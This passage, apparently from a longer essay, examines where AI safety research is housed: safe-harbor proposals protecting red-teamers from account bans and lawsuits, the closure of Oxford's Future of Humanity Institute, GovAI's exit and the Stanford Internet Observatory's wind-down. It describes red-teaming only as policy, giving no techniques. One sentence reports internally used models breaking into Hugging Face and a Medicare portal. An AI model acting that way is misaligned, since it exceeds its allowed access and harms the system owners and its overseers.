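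Researchers who try to make a model misbehave risk losing their accounts if they use it as customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies' terms of service prohibit much of what a tester has to do, such as getting around a chatbot's safeguards. It reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized.

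The less visible effect is on what people choose to study. Some testers picked milder problems to stay out of trouble. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, because nobody can suspend a copy on your own computer. Longpre et al. gathered these impressions from informal conversations with colleagues and acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal promise and a technical one. The legal promise was not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. Meta and Anthropic had already made a similar promise for traditional security research, but reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was taking this decision away from the company. The technical promise was not to suspend such people's accounts.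 A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

A company might object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, so someone who published a dangerous exploit without warning would lose it. This answer is good for lawsuits but weaker for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut someone off while they are still asking about explosives. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would favor people at well-known universities, which is one of the problems the proposal was meant to solve.

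More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. The results so far are modest. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, but left its scope somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which drew on the same review of seven companies, concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

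The US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Researchers lost less than it seems, because the office also clarified that the usual research techniques don't violate the ban, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains.

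In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else does. But Johnson (2026) notes in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, and some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year.

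Legislators haven't filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on frontier AI, four of which had become law, and found no safe harbor in any of them for a related group, security researchers who use a model to test other systems. The bills don't punish these researchers, but they require developers to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, which gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. Connecticut's law at least defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes tests the system's owner has agreed to.

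Linford (2026), in *Two labs urge a slowdown as the power to check spreads*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive pledged that September to give outside evaluators permanent access. If the company keeps this pledge, a few evaluators may see much more than they would under a safe harbor, but the pledge won't protect a graduate student who finds a flaw without being invited to look for one.

Another limit of the 2024 proposal is that it covered only models that companies had released to the public. The models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in internal use at OpenAI, so no promise to customers would have let a professor test them beforehand. Professors can test such models only if the company invites them or a law requires it to give them access.

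### Why two groups left Oxford

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began with part of a large gift to Oxford from the entrepreneur James Martin. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its staff didn't have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. It outgrew the faculty and came to employ mostly non-philosophers. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

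Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded Humanity Institute* reports that Bostrom blamed "death by bureaucracy". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* gives examples. Staff invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Jan Kulveit, later the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was offered money to extend a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

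The faculty also complained that institute staff traveled without risk assessments and once left it paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had canceled. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for research scholars, made a more serious criticism when he resigned in 2021, writing that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. According to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, the institute acknowledged in its final report that it had invested too little in university politics. By then its staff had asked their biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Ough was told that this was badly received.

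The choice of host seems to have mattered more than any hostility to the subject. A philosophy faculty values well-cited papers in philosophy journals, and it had little reason to put up with a large institute that produced something else. Hostility is an unlikely explanation because Oxford announced its AI governance initiative while the institute was still under the freeze, and housed the initiative in an interdisciplinary school. In its statement on the closure, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university also thanked the institute and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue its work.

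The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the institute earlier. It had been part of the institute since 2018 and became an independent nonprofit in 2021, according to GovAI. Its director, Allan Dafoe, was taking a senior job at DeepMind, and Oxford wouldn't let him hold both posts. The center's status at the university depended on him, so it left. Its leaders had already considered leaving because a nonprofit would have less paperwork and most of its members worked elsewhere.

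Leaving Oxford also removed a safeguard against conflicts of interest. Dafoe was to remain a co-leader of GovAI, which studied how governments should regulate companies like his new employer. A critic promptly asked how that could work. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions and that it took no money from private companies. Those rules are sensible, but GovAI had to write and enforce them itself, whereas Oxford's rule forced people to choose between a university post and a company job. Some other universities, such as Toronto, are less strict and allow joint posts.

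### Political pressure at Stanford

The Stanford Internet Observatory's troubles came from outside the university. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, started it in 2019 to study the abuse of social media and other online technology. During the 2020 election it helped track false claims about voting and reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. A House committee subpoenaed Stanford, and activists sued.

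In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. Stamos had already stepped down as director, and Stanford hadn't renewed the contract of its best-known researcher, Renée DiResta. Stanford denied giving in to pressure, said the founding grants were running out and promised that work on child safety would continue under new leadership. Pressure and a lack of funding could both have played a part, since donors may avoid a group that attracts subpoenas. About two weeks later the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against the federal government because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused their injuries.

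Its work on AI shows what such a group can contribute. In 2023 it found suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset's owners then took it offline.

### Staying or leaving

Tenure lets professors publish unwelcome findings without losing their jobs, and people usually give it as the main reason to stay at a university. It doesn't protect the many people in these centers who are on temporary contracts. Oxford and Stanford could both close down most of a group's work by letting contracts expire. Tenure helps a center mainly if its leaders have it and are willing to fight for everyone else.

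Freedom to publish is a better reason for a university home. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, so researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Universities don't have a department that does this. They also have plenty of students, including the engineers Oxford funds to work on governance, and lawyers who work near computer scientists. A university's name helps too, because legislators will listen to a professor sooner than to a two-year-old nonprofit they have never heard of.

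The strongest reason to leave a university is speed. The fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, compared that wait to three years in other fields. A university that needs months to approve an engineer's contract may lose the engineer to a company. Doctoral students also earn about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

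A nonprofit can hire faster than a university center and avoid dealing with a difficult faculty, but it may depend on a single donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. University centers take its money too, but their professors would still have salaries if the grants stopped. Independence from a university also offers little protection from politics, since Congress can subpoena a nonprofit as easily as it can Stanford, and a small nonprofit has no legal department to respond.

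A university suits work that takes years and needs several disciplines, such as deciding what a duty of loyalty should mean for an AI agent. A nonprofit is better for testing each new model within weeks of its release. That may be partly why Kapoor and colleagues made STABL a nonprofit, since they want it to test AI frequently on long, messy tasks as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor chose to build the lab this way even though Princeton's center is about as suitable a host as this kind of research could have. The center belongs to both the engineering and public affairs schools, so they weren't escaping a single-discipline faculty like Bostrom's.
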